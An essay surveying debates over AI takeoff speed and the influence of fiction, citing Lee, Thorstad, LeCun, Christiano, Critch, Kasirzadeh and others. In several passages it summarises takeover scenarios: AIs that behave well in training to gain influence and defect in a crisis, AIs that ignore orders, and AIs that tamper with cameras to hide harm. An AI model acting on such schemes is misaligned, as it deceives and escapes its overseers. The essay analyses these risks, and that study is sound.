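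Timothy B. Lee, in the August 2024 essay for Understanding AI, argued that resembling science fiction is not enough reason to dismiss fast takeoff, since self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago. His example of film-like simplification was *The Imitation Game*, a film about the codebreaker Alan Turing. In the film, Turing has the decisive idea in a bar, races back to his machine and breaks the German codes in under three minutes, and about six mathematicians do all the work. In reality, cryptographers already knew the idea, the methods took months to refine, and thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

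Lee thought fast takeoff depended on a similar decisive moment, when an AI becomes able to redesign itself. He cited Meta's technical paper on its language model Llama 3.1 as evidence against this. By his count, Meta used earlier Llama models more than 30 times to filter or produce training data, so AI was already helping to build AI without any dramatic turning point. Meanwhile, the human team grew from about 170 people for Llama 2 to 736, made up of 220 core contributors, 312 other contributors and 204 people thanked for their help. Lee expected that AI might soon write 80 to 95 percent of the code for new models. Even if it then took over completely, he saw no reason for a sudden jump, because it would already be doing most of the work.

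Without the references to Turing and the bar, the argument updates Hanson's 2008 claim that good tools need many contributors. The figures are good evidence of how Meta built a model in 2024, but they cannot show how many people a later model will need.

The claim that there would be no jump is doubtful. If people do 10% of a job and AI does the rest almost instantly, the job can go at most ten times faster than when people did everything. The limit is 20 times if people do 5%, and 100 times if they do 1%. Once people do nothing, their labour sets no limit, so the largest gains come at the end. One reader objected in the comments that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only once the last few human bottlenecks disappear. Another replied in effect that the end is also the hardest part, as engineers found with self-driving cars. If so, a sharp acceleration could come after a long wait,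 or never.

Lee then criticized the idea of a single superintelligence, which he compared to a comic-book supervillain. When OpenAI releases a model, each customer gets a separate copy. Lee thought this would continue because a company cannot usefully use all its computing power on one copy of a model, just as sixty men cannot dig a hole in one second because one man can dig it in sixty. The company has to run many copies and sell them. People could then use their own copies to defend themselves, much as a chess player with a strong program has a fair chance against another program.

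This argument doesn't depend on a supervillain either, but it is about who holds power after a takeoff. A week-long takeoff could still produce a million copies of an AI. The copies would share the same training, so a hidden flaw in one would probably be in all of them.

The lone genius came up in Lee's reply to the writer Gwern Branwen, who had argued in 2016 that AIs free to act will outcompete AIs that wait for human approval. Lee answered that people can leave small decisions to a machine and keep the large ones, as a passenger in a self-driving taxi chooses the destination. Lee also considered the possibility that the AI's reasons would be too deep for anyone to follow, and called it the film cliché of the misunderstood genius. The real Turing had to explain his machine to his superiors and make it simple enough for hundreds of people to operate. This argument also doesn't depend on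 the film comparison, and it too is about human control rather than speed.

Lee also used the film comparison against slow scenarios. The writers Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks expect people to gradually lose control to billions of AIs that grow richer and more powerful than humans. Lee thought their scenario depended on picturing AIs as people with ambitions, as films do.

### Thorstad's growth argument

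In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in detail against the claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. He makes almost no reference to fiction. His opening paragraph mentions "murderous androids", but none of his arguments depends on them.

Ordinary exponential growth is usually too slow for this. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Many proponents therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, so that the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Bostrom's version puts particular values into his equation, optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Let intelligence, I, start at 1. Suppose outside researchers supply a constant effort of 1, the AI adds an effort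 equal to I, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Then:

rate of change in I = k × I × (1 + I)

If k is set so that outside effort alone would double I every 18 months, the first doubling takes 7.5 months with the AI's help. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold shortly before month 18 and becomes infinite at month 18.

The crucial assumption is that improvement gets easier as the AI gets smarter. Bostrom supported it with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he supposed had taken roughly constant effort. Thorstad replied that the effort needed to sustain the doublings rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold from 1972 to 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.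 If improvement instead gets harder as the AI gets smarter, there is no intelligence explosion.

Thorstad gave other reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, just as it would if people still did a tenth of the job. Rapid growth also tends to end. A well-known model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

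These arguments are strongest against growth through many orders of magnitude. Thorstad allowed that diminishing returns may do little to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. A takeoff that lasted months and stopped well short of infinity could stay within that range and might still let an AI overpower people. Even if research could speed up only tenfold, a decade of work at the present pace would take a year.

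### The 2009 panel

In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened leading researchers to consider AI's long-term future. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel doubted the radical views of "futurists and science-fiction authors", and Horvitz and Selman linked public fears to popular novels and films. Thorstad quotes the panel's complaint about people who dwell on radical outcomes with an ellipsis in place of the words naming those people, who included science-fiction writers.

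Apart from its references to fiction, the panel gave little argument for its verdict. Horvitz and Selman wanted scientists to explain to the public the "rationale" for their comfort, but their interim report does not set it out. One clue is their remark that AI scientists openly described progress as somewhat disappointing after years of high hopes. People who had watched machines struggle for decades had a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, whatever films they had seen.

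Later events support this reading. Bart Selman, one of the panel's two chairs, recalled in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, according to Selman, because machines were finally starting to see and hear after more than fifty years of work. The idea of an intelligence explosion looked as much like fiction as before, so the resemblance cannot fully explain these researchers' earlier doubts, and may not explain them at all. Distrust of outsiders, who included novelists, may have played some part in 2009.

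### Other prominent sceptics

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook and later at Meta, is one of the most prominent researchers to have ridiculed the idea of a sudden takeover. In the *Wall Street Journal* report *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, Castellanos (2017) described robots attacking humanity as a "Hollywood-like idea". The phrase is the reporter's, not a quotation from LeCun, and it refers to evil robots, not rapid progress.

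In June 2023, according to 21st Century Chronicle, LeCun described a fear that scientists would switch on a system that would "take over the world within minutes", and called this "preposterously ridiculous". Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* attaches the same two words to the broader idea that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. His reasons were that progress would come in steps, perhaps with an AI as capable as a rat along the way, and that the system would sit in a data centre with an off switch. Neither argument depends on a comparison with film. In 2026, he argued that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" because they cannot predict what their actions will do (Brown University, 2026). That is a reason to think a takeoff is not close, but it has little bearing on how long one would last.

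The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "much more akin to science fiction" than to technical or philosophical work, and argued that science fiction had helped to motivate it. His main evidence was that Bostrom's AI, which cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong, resembles HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has a fixed goal hidden from the crew. Wilks conceded that Bostrom mentions no fiction at that point. The comparison also leaves out takeoff, because HAL never redesigns itself into something far more intelligent.

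Wilks had better objections, which don't depend on HAL. He saw no reason why a faster mind should also become a deeper one. He thought Bostrom's equation was merely decorative, because it had the form of Ohm's law (current equals voltage divided by resistance) but no quantities anyone could measure. He also asked why several superintelligences would fight instead of cooperating. The first two objections bear directly on takeoff.

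The philosopher Luciano Floridi's *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022) called it immoral "to speculate about Hollywood scenarios" while 2.2 billion people lack safe drinking water. Like Dennett's, that argument is about priorities, but Floridi gave others. He also argued that the bare possibility of superintelligence is no reason to expect it, just as nobody should plan for immortality because it can't be disproved, and that growth curves flatten. *The Economist* once joked that, on present trends, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would eventually dwarf the planet.

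Floridi's boldest claim was that current and foreseeable AI has no intelligence, and that adding zeros only gives zero. But takeoff is about what machines can do, and Floridi expected them to perform more and more tasks, including some beyond human ability. His argument would therefore not rule out a takeoff even if he were right about intelligence.

Among these critics, only Dennett relies mainly on the resemblance to fiction. Brooks, Wilks and Floridi all use it prominently, but each has a case that doesn't depend on it. These examples probably understate how common bare dismissal is, because people who write essays and give lectures tend to have arguments, and someone who heard about fast takeoff, thought of *Terminator* and lost interest would leave nothing to quote.

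### Did Hollywood invent the idea?

*A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* collects rules of thumb that might lead a sensible outsider to ignore warnings about AI takeover ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). According to one, the concern came from Hollywood, where writers choose premises to entertain, and not from AI researchers.

The idea of fast takeoff had serious scientific backing from the start, although its backers could be badly wrong about dates. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would need little time "to outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. In a 1959 report quoted by Stafforini, Good described machines designing better machines and wrote that an "explosion" would clearly follow, ending in either utopia or extermination. According to Open Philanthropy (2016), Good guessed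 that a useful artificial brain was 20 years away, within a factor of 1.5 (about 13 to 30 years), which was far too soon.

Machine takeovers did appear in fiction first, however. *R.U.R.* came three decades before Turing's prediction, and Good remarked in 1965 that the point about ultraintelligent machines was seldom made "outside of science fiction", which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously. The rebuttal therefore shows that researchers had their own arguments, but not that fiction had no influence on them. Researchers also influenced fiction. Floridi notes that Good was a consultant on *2001*, which weakens Wilks's inference from HAL to Bostrom, because the film and Bostrom's book could both owe something to Good.

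Fast takeoff could be true even if Hollywood had invented the idea. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. If President Roosevelt had read the novel first, he might have dismissed Einstein and Szilard's 1939 letter about nuclear weapons as science fiction. On this view, novelists are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets". Wells also underestimated the pace, since his bombs burned for days instead of exploding all at once.

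Other rules of thumb may matter more than the one about Hollywood. One reader of the list, who already knew the arguments for AI risk, still found six of the rules quite compelling, including the complaints that the claim is too extreme and that nobody has described a concrete threat. The Hollywood rule was not among the six. The columnist Ross Douthat similarly objected that the alarmists lack "a simple scenario of risk", nearly the opposite of Lee's complaint that their scenarios are as simple as a film.

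## Were accounts of gradual failure overlooked as undramatic or trusted as realistic?

Douthat's complaint that AI alarmists lack a simple scenario applies most strongly to gradual failure, which is hard to describe in a few sentences because it has no villain and no decisive moment. Perhaps people have overlooked it for that reason, or perhaps they believe it too readily because it sounds like ordinary life.

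### Five accounts

The idea of gradual failure is older than the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler wrote in a New Zealand newspaper that "day by day we are becoming more subservient" to machines. He described growing dependence, with no single moment of takeover.

In 2002, Bostrom included gradual failure in a classification of existential risks, which would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. In a "bang", a fairly sudden disaster causes extinction. In a "crunch", humans survive but never develop much beyond their present condition. In a "shriek", they develop further, but only into a narrow and undesirable version of what was possible. In a "whimper", an advanced civilization arises, then gradually and irreversibly evolves until almost everything people value is gone.

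The whimper that worried Bostrom most is evolutionary. If humanity's descendants race to colonize space, those who spend all their resources on sending out more colonizers will outnumber those who keep some back for other purposes, until eventually nobody is left who cares about anything but colonizing. He thought this could take a long time, but that choices made fairly soon might make it impossible to stop.

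Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described something much closer to the present. The essay has a sudden part and a slow part, which starts from the observation that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping those that work, but it can't learn this way to help him decide whether he should, because nobody can quickly score the result. Machine learning therefore tends to improve persuasion faster than understanding, and to reduce reported crime faster than actual crime.

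Companies, police forces and legislatures come to depend on these systems. A police force that wants fewer complaints solves problems at first, but eventually hides its failures and manipulates citizens. For a while, people notice these problems and fix them, but the fixes eventually become too complicated for humans to reason about. Meanwhile, many people really are getting richer. Educated observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something is.

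The sudden part concerns AI systems that seek influence. Behaving well during training is a good strategy for gaining influence, so training could favour such systems without anyone noticing. They remain useful as long as people could manage without them. Later, during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, automated systems fail one after another, and the influence-seeking ones no longer have a reason to cooperate. Afterwards, people cannot get rid of them. Christiano also described a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order and it is ignored.

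In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told several stories in which no one person or machine is to blame. In the main one, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than governments can follow, and within a few years most have no human workers. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended to stop, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

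Critch then retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. Each version ends the same way, because those who hold back lose to their competitors. He compared this to a group that reaches a restaurant no matter who walks in front. He also wrote a fast version, in which software agents have deals with almost every major company by day 150 and begin covering the Earth with self-copying factories early in the second year. Each factory produces five more a day, so one could become more than sixty million in ten days if none shut down.

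The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasted "decisive" risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until some event causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, convincing fakes have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts become larger wars.

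*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a failure with no single triggering event. They argued that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, much of the pressure to serve human interests disappears. In their account, people lose economic importance as machines take over their work and then the decisions, and AI-generated material comes to dominate culture. Governments may remain efficient but stop answering to citizens.

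| Account | Time it takes | Sudden event |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's evolutionary whimper | Possibly very long | None |
| Christiano, slow part | Perhaps only a few years | None |
| Christiano, sudden part | Years of growing dependence, then a rapid collapse | Cascading failure of automated systems |
| Critch's automated companies | Years, or little more than one year in the fast version | None |
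| Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse | From the late 2020s to 2040 in her example | Cyberattack on power grids |
| Kulveit and colleagues' disempowerment | Undated | None |

Some of these accounts are less gradual than their reputation suggests. In the comments on his essay, Christiano conceded that even the slow part was "misleading" about time, because he expected dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before much more rapid change. He wrote that if people are building a shell of solar collectors around the sun in 2050, it is not clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He thought a robot takeover might follow roughly a year after things went wrong.

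### Did they come late or go unread?

If dullness had held these accounts back, they should have appeared later than the dramatic ones or found fewer readers. The evidence on timing is mixed. Butler's essay came almost ninety years before Turing predicted that machines would take control, and Bostrom described bangs and whimpers in the same paper. But Bostrom gave bangs eleven headings and whimpers only three, counting the catch-all headings for anything he had not foreseen.

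Christiano said that none of the concerns in his essay were new. Critch listed several predecessors, including Scott Alexander's 2016 account of an "ascended economy", a network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard them. A systematic defence of the accumulative view came late in academic philosophy. In a paper published ten years after *Superintelligence*, Kasirzadeh wrote that the philosophical literature had not adequately represented that view.

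These accounts had readers among specialists. Christiano's essay has 437 points and 55 comments on LessWrong, the forum where much of the takeoff debate took place, and the site's moderators recommended it. Critch's has 271 points and 64 comments. The points come from readers' votes and are hard to interpret without a comparison, ideally with a dramatic account by an equally well-known writer in the same year. But an essay this popular was not overlooked on that forum. Jan Kulveit commented on Christiano's essay six years before *Gradual Disempowerment*.

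The general public may be different. Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, point out that *Superintelligence* covers futures in which no single AI takes over. In one of them, a highly productive economy continues with no conscious beings left to enjoy it, which Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children". But the example that became famous was the superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and turns the planet into them. Kasirzadeh uses it to represent the conventional view, and Matthew Butterick, in *Domination*, retells it to explain why an AI need not be evil to be dangerous.

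The paperclip example is more dramatic than an economy without people. It is also much simpler, and Kasirzadeh called it "simple and elegant" while arguing against relying on it. Its fame therefore cannot show whether drama or simplicity mattered.

People may also have ignored gradual failure because it seemed less terrible. In a popular retelling of Bostrom's classification, Moore (2016) described whimpers as "essentially the best-case existential threat scenarios". Anyone who agreed would reasonably worry about them last. Moore's description fits a civilization that flourishes for a very long time before it declines, but it fits Critch's stories much less well, since everyone in them dies.

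### Slow harm as a storytelling problem

The best-known argument that slow harm is hard to narrate comes from writing about the environment. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon defined slow violence as harm that happens gradually and out of sight, spread so widely over time and space that people usually don't regard it as violence. His examples include toxic waste, deforestation and the lasting effects of chemical weapons and radiation. A burning tower or an avalanche holds an audience's attention better than a poison that acts over decades. Nixon looked for a remedy in the work of authors such as Rachel Carson and Ken Saro-Wiwa, who found images and characters that made slow damage visible.

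Nixon interpreted books and political campaigns, and did not measure how audiences responded. His subtitle also points to a cause other than slowness. The victims of slow violence are mostly poor, and the governments and companies responsible have reasons to look away, so the same harm might be just as invisible if it happened faster. The comparison with AI is therefore looser, because gradual AI failure would eventually hurt rich and powerful people too. It is closer in the early years, when a few people would lose jobs or rights while company owners did well.

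Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas applied a similar idea to existential risk in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018). They argued that researchers concentrate on hazards with a single origin and a clear path to extinction, such as a supervolcano, a nuclear war or a misaligned AI. They wanted more work on vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that make a society less able to withstand a shock, and on exposure, the ways a hazard reaches people. On this view, processes that nobody would call existential on their own might combine into a catastrophe, as in Kasirzadeh's later scenario.

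Despite its title, "Governing Boring Apocalypses" mainly criticizes how researchers classify risks. It contrasts boring apocalypses with more "spectacular" ones, but gives no evidence that anyone neglected the boring ones because they seemed dull.

The writers on AI who come closest to blaming stories criticize something other than their pace. Critch urged researchers to look beyond the default "cast" of agents that people use to tell stories about the future. His complaint is about missing characters, and it applies equally to his fast stories. He also told readers not to concentrate on how quickly the technology takes off. Butterick argued that a preferred narrative about AI hides more probable political, economic and cultural harm. Literary Hub made a related criticism of films in which machines rise and humans fight back, because in them something essential in humanity always survives.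 None of them showed that readers gave up on a gradual account because it was dull.

Bostrom, who named the good-story bias, is the most obvious candidate to claim that gradual failure was overlooked as undramatic. But his example of an unfairly neglected boring future was sudden extinction. He called bangs, or sudden disasters, the most obvious kind of existential risk. He wrote that evolutionary erosion, one of the gradual failures he called whimpers, was "conceptually more complicated" than nearly all the other risks he had considered. This suggests a simpler explanation, that people neglect gradual failure because it is harder to understand.

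### Explanations that don't involve drama

Accounts of gradual failure may have been overlooked because they lack a convincing mechanism, rather than because they are undramatic. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections to the slow part of Christiano's essay, without treating any as decisive, and questions whether that part is likely enough to worry about. It is unclear, for example, why nobody would replace a city's crime software if it started deceiving citizens.

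Christiano answered that reform becomes too complicated for unaided humans, that the systems come to resist it, and that countries that stop using them fall behind economically and militarily. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, doubted that such a halfway state could last. He argued that if AI is fairly well aligned with human wishes, people will use it to build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage. If they have already lost the power to do that, they will soon lose nearly everything else. On his view, slow decline is at most a short stage before one of these two extremes, which is a good reason to give it less attention.

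Gradual failure may also have been overlooked because it offers no obvious technical problem to work on. A programmer can study a single misaligned system, but competition between companies looks like a matter for economists and regulators. Critch feared that almost no technical researchers both worried about existential risk and studied many interacting agents. As a result, he thought, people in the humanities and social sciences were making most of the progress on these risks.

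Kasirzadeh offered a similar account of why research on existential risk and research on the everyday harms of AI had drifted apart. Existential-risk researchers had concentrated on models in which an agent acts on an environment. Many also subscribed to movements such as effective altruism, which some researchers on everyday harms found problematic or beside the point. These reasons are intellectual and social, but they are hard to separate completely from storytelling, because most stories also follow an agent pursuing a goal against an uncooperative world. Thinking in terms of agents could have made the dramatic scenarios seem natural, or the scenarios could have encouraged that way of thinking.

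The simplest explanation for why accounts of gradual failure were overlooked is that many people expected fast takeoff to come first. The slow failure in Christiano's essay depends on AI spreading throughout society while people still have some control. He wrote that a fast enough takeoff would make his expectations "look more like the caricature", with the same basic problems arising inside an AI laboratory. Someone who expected takeoff to take a few days therefore had a sound reason to ignore accounts of failure over years.

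If this explanation is right, interest in gradual failure should grow as more people come to expect a slow takeoff, even if the stories stay just as dull. The publication dates are consistent with this. Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" in 2018 and *What failure looks like* a year later, and Critch, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit followed with their own accounts of gradual failure. But AI also came into much wider use over those years, which could have drawn attention to gradual harms whatever people believed about takeoff.

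### Did it seem more realistic than it was?

Christiano introduced his essay as a "more realistic picture" than the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. He made a similar point in a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, saying it was most likely that things go wrong in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. Kasirzadeh likewise defended her model as a "more realistic portrayal" because it allows for the complexity that the paperclip example leaves out.

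A scenario can seem realistic because it is lifelike, even if it isn't accurate. Adding police forces, investors and regulators makes a scenario more lifelike, but each added detail is one more thing that has to happen for it to come true. Christiano acknowledged that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. His broader claim, that AI systems could gain influence in many different ways, doesn't depend on the details.

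Critch used lifelikeness more directly as support. He suggested that readers who found his stories easy to envision probably did so because the competitive pressures behind them seemed fairly realistic. That may be true, but years of news about lay-offs, automated management and companies that outgrow their regulators could also make the stories easy to envision, whether or not they are likely. Bostrom described the same mechanism, but with films rather than news.

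The novelist Amitav Ghosh gave a reason why educated readers in particular might trust slow accounts. In *The Great Derangement* (2016), he tried to explain why literary fiction has dealt so little with climate change. He argued that the modern novel developed alongside modern ideas of probability, and that it achieved realism by concentrating on everyday life and moving extraordinary events into the background. Writers who kept such events in the foreground ended up in genres, such as science fiction, that critics took less seriously.

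In 1978, Ghosh was caught in a tornado in Delhi, a city with no earlier tornado on record. He often wanted to use it in a novel but never managed to, because he thought he would not believe such a scene in someone else's book. The tornado was real, but it looked contrived by the standards of the realist novel. Ghosh also noted that nineteenth-century geologists similarly preferred gradual change to catastrophe.

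Readers with these habits might find Christiano's misled investors believable and an overnight takeover vulgar before considering any argument. Ghosh was not writing about AI, though, and his evidence is literary history and his own experience. His argument is also in tension with Nixon's. Nixon thought audiences pay too little attention to slow harm, while Ghosh thought serious fiction has trouble with sudden harm. Both can be right if, for example, television viewers overlook the gradual disasters that readers of literary novels find most convincing.

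Yudkowsky suspected a more personal attraction, the pleasure of imagining a world that finally pays attention. He was criticizing Christiano's claim that widespread alarm would come before incredibly powerful AI, and his suspicion fits that claim better than it fits *What failure looks like*. In the 2019 essay, the people who saw the problem coming are never proved right. The public vaguely senses that something is wrong and supports badly aimed reforms, while educated people have legitimate arguments about whether life is getting better. If people fix small failures well, there may not even be a medium-sized disaster to warn them. Wishful thinking might help explain confidence that the world will respond in time, but it is a poor explanation for belief in gradual failure.

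### How Vox retold the essay

The journalist Dylan Matthews brought Christiano's essay to a general audience in a 2019 Vox article titled "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." A large outlet had therefore covered an account without a film plot, and its headline emphasized the contrast with film.

Matthews wrote that the slow part ends in human irrelevance, with people becoming agents of the machines they created. In his version of the sudden part, society breaks down because the systems fail, and machines that are very good at persuading people remain and give advice. He took "influence" to mean influence over other people, like the influence a start-up founder needs with investors.

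Shulman objected that this left out the violence. Christiano used "influence-seeking" to mean something closer to what living things do. Patterns that tend to gain power and numbers spread, and they may come into conflict with humans who stand in the way. The AIs could end up controlling armies, taking humanity's resources and killing people. Shulman mostly blamed Christiano's phrasing, which he said "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that the scenarios contain no robot armies.

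Christiano agreed that the article had made this mistake, that "influence" was a misleading word, and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he defended keeping robot armies in the background. He thought the decisive loss of control would come before any war, and that by the time robots were killing everyone it would be far too late. He also thought the image of robots killing people makes the problem look too easy. A rule against killing people is one of the simpler things to specify, so someone who thinks of murder as the main danger may be satisfied with a solution that doesn't address the rest.

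Shulman was not fully persuaded. He pointed out that Christiano had previously described AIs that tamper with cameras so that everything looks good on screen, which would also hide a massacre. Christiano replied that he was describing the most probable failures, in which people have at least prevented the crudest kinds. He added that his median expectation was for people to avoid catastrophe altogether.

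Christiano also considered how the article had come to be wrong. The sudden part, he wrote, "really is more like Terminator". He could not tell whether Matthews had misread it and so arrived at the contrast with films, or had wanted the contrast and adjusted the sudden part to fit. If Matthews had wanted the contrast, story shape did affect what the public learned. In that case, the slow part made an attractive article because it was unlike a film, and Matthews left the violence out of the sudden part to match. This is only one article, and the explanation is uncertain, but it is a more direct sign that story shape had an effect than anything in the evidence for neglect.

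Another commenter, the researcher Wei Dai, worried that Christiano's essay on gradual failure was so memorable that readers could easily come to see the risk it described as the only one. Dai listed others, such as AIs that merge until one of them controls a country's economy.

### The missing conflict

Jedlička (2026) made the most detailed attack on the realism of these accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He focused on Kasirzadeh and on Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that both depict societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. History gives little reason to expect such passivity. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička imagined a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the technology,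 and radicals who have lost their livelihoods to it.

People also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička thought expectations about AI could work in the same way, and used the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the anticipation of superintelligence, whether or not it ever arrives. AI progress could then be smooth while politics changed abruptly. He also expected the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

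The objection is overstated as a description of these accounts. Kasirzadeh's scenario has protests, riots and wars, and citizens who resist surveillance and provoke more of it. Her diagram of the decline zigzags to allow for temporary recoveries. But conflict in her account only makes things worse. Jedlička's observation that the feedback in both accounts runs one way is better supported. In neither account does a popular movement slow the process, although campaigns against other technologies have sometimes done so.

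Kulveit and colleagues expected little successful revolt because, as Jedlička acknowledges, they assumed that a security apparatus strengthened by AI would prevent it. This assumption deserves more weight than he gave it, since some past revolutions succeeded only when soldiers refused to fire on crowds, and automated forces might not refuse.

Earlier writers had also anticipated the problem, and replied that people do resist but lose to competition. In one of Critch's versions, citizens ask their governments to shut the automated companies down, and the governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Christiano allowed that some states might stop, but expected them to lose out to their rivals.

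Jedlička's examples are partly consistent with that reply. He conceded that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, so his examples are better evidence that people will fight over AI than that they will win. But even a failed revolt would change the timing and might turn a slow decline into an abrupt crisis, so a forecast without one is probably too smooth. Adding strikes, elections and civil unrest would make the accounts of gradual failure both more believable and more dramatic.

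## Does fiction change how fast people expect AI to move?

Fiction can only have shaped opinion about takeoff if stories change what people expect. Psychologists have studied whether they do since the 1970s, mostly with elections, crimes and natural disasters. More recently, researchers have shown people warnings about AI and measured how their opinions changed. For the few writers who built the case for a fast takeoff, the best evidence of fiction's influence is what they wrote about their own reading.

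### Stories and probability

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Adding the invasion cannot raise the probability, but the average estimate was 0.47% with the invasion and 0.14% without it.

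Adding a cause had a similar effect in other problems. Among 245 Canadian students, those who read about a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people put its probability at 3.1%. Those who read only about a flood that deadly somewhere in North America put it at 2.2%. In another problem, students ranked the likely findings of a police investigation into a secretive businessman. When no motive was given, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. That rose to 50% when the finding said he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police.

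The effect was weaker when people could easily think of the cause themselves. Forecasters gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, and the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36% chance. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that anyone who imagines a large drop in oil use already thinks of rising prices. In their experience, an added cause helps most when it is plausible, fairly likely on its own and not obvious.

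If this carries over to AI, a story about fast takeoff should raise readers' estimates of its likelihood less than a story about gradual failure would. Almost everyone knows the plot in which a machine wakes up and attacks, so telling it again adds no new cause. Few readers would have thought of the cause Christiano describes, a police force that learns to hide its failures. However, Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make an outcome reached by one chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. That would make a single project's breakthrough seem more likely than an equally probable loss of control that could happen in many ways.

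Many people judge a more detailed event more probable even when they see both descriptions, which helps answer an objection to the Istanbul result. Each forecaster there saw only one version, so nobody contradicted himself, and reading about an invasion of Poland may have reminded people of a real danger and given them a reason to raise their estimates. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. The second is less probable, yet 58% chose it. When the age belonged to a different man, and so didn't help explain the heart attack, the error rate fell to 29%.

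This kind of error has replicated well, and *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* refers to hundreds of studies and a wide range of populations. The error is fairly easy to reduce. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When they asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only about a quarter made that error. A forecaster who counts cases is much less likely to be misled by a good story.

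Other psychologists asked people to imagine an event. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll (1978) had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found similar effects when people imagined being arrested or winning a contest. They also had canvassers describe cable television to some householders and ask others to picture themselves enjoying it. Nearly half of those asked to picture it later subscribed, compared with about a fifth of those who only heard it described.

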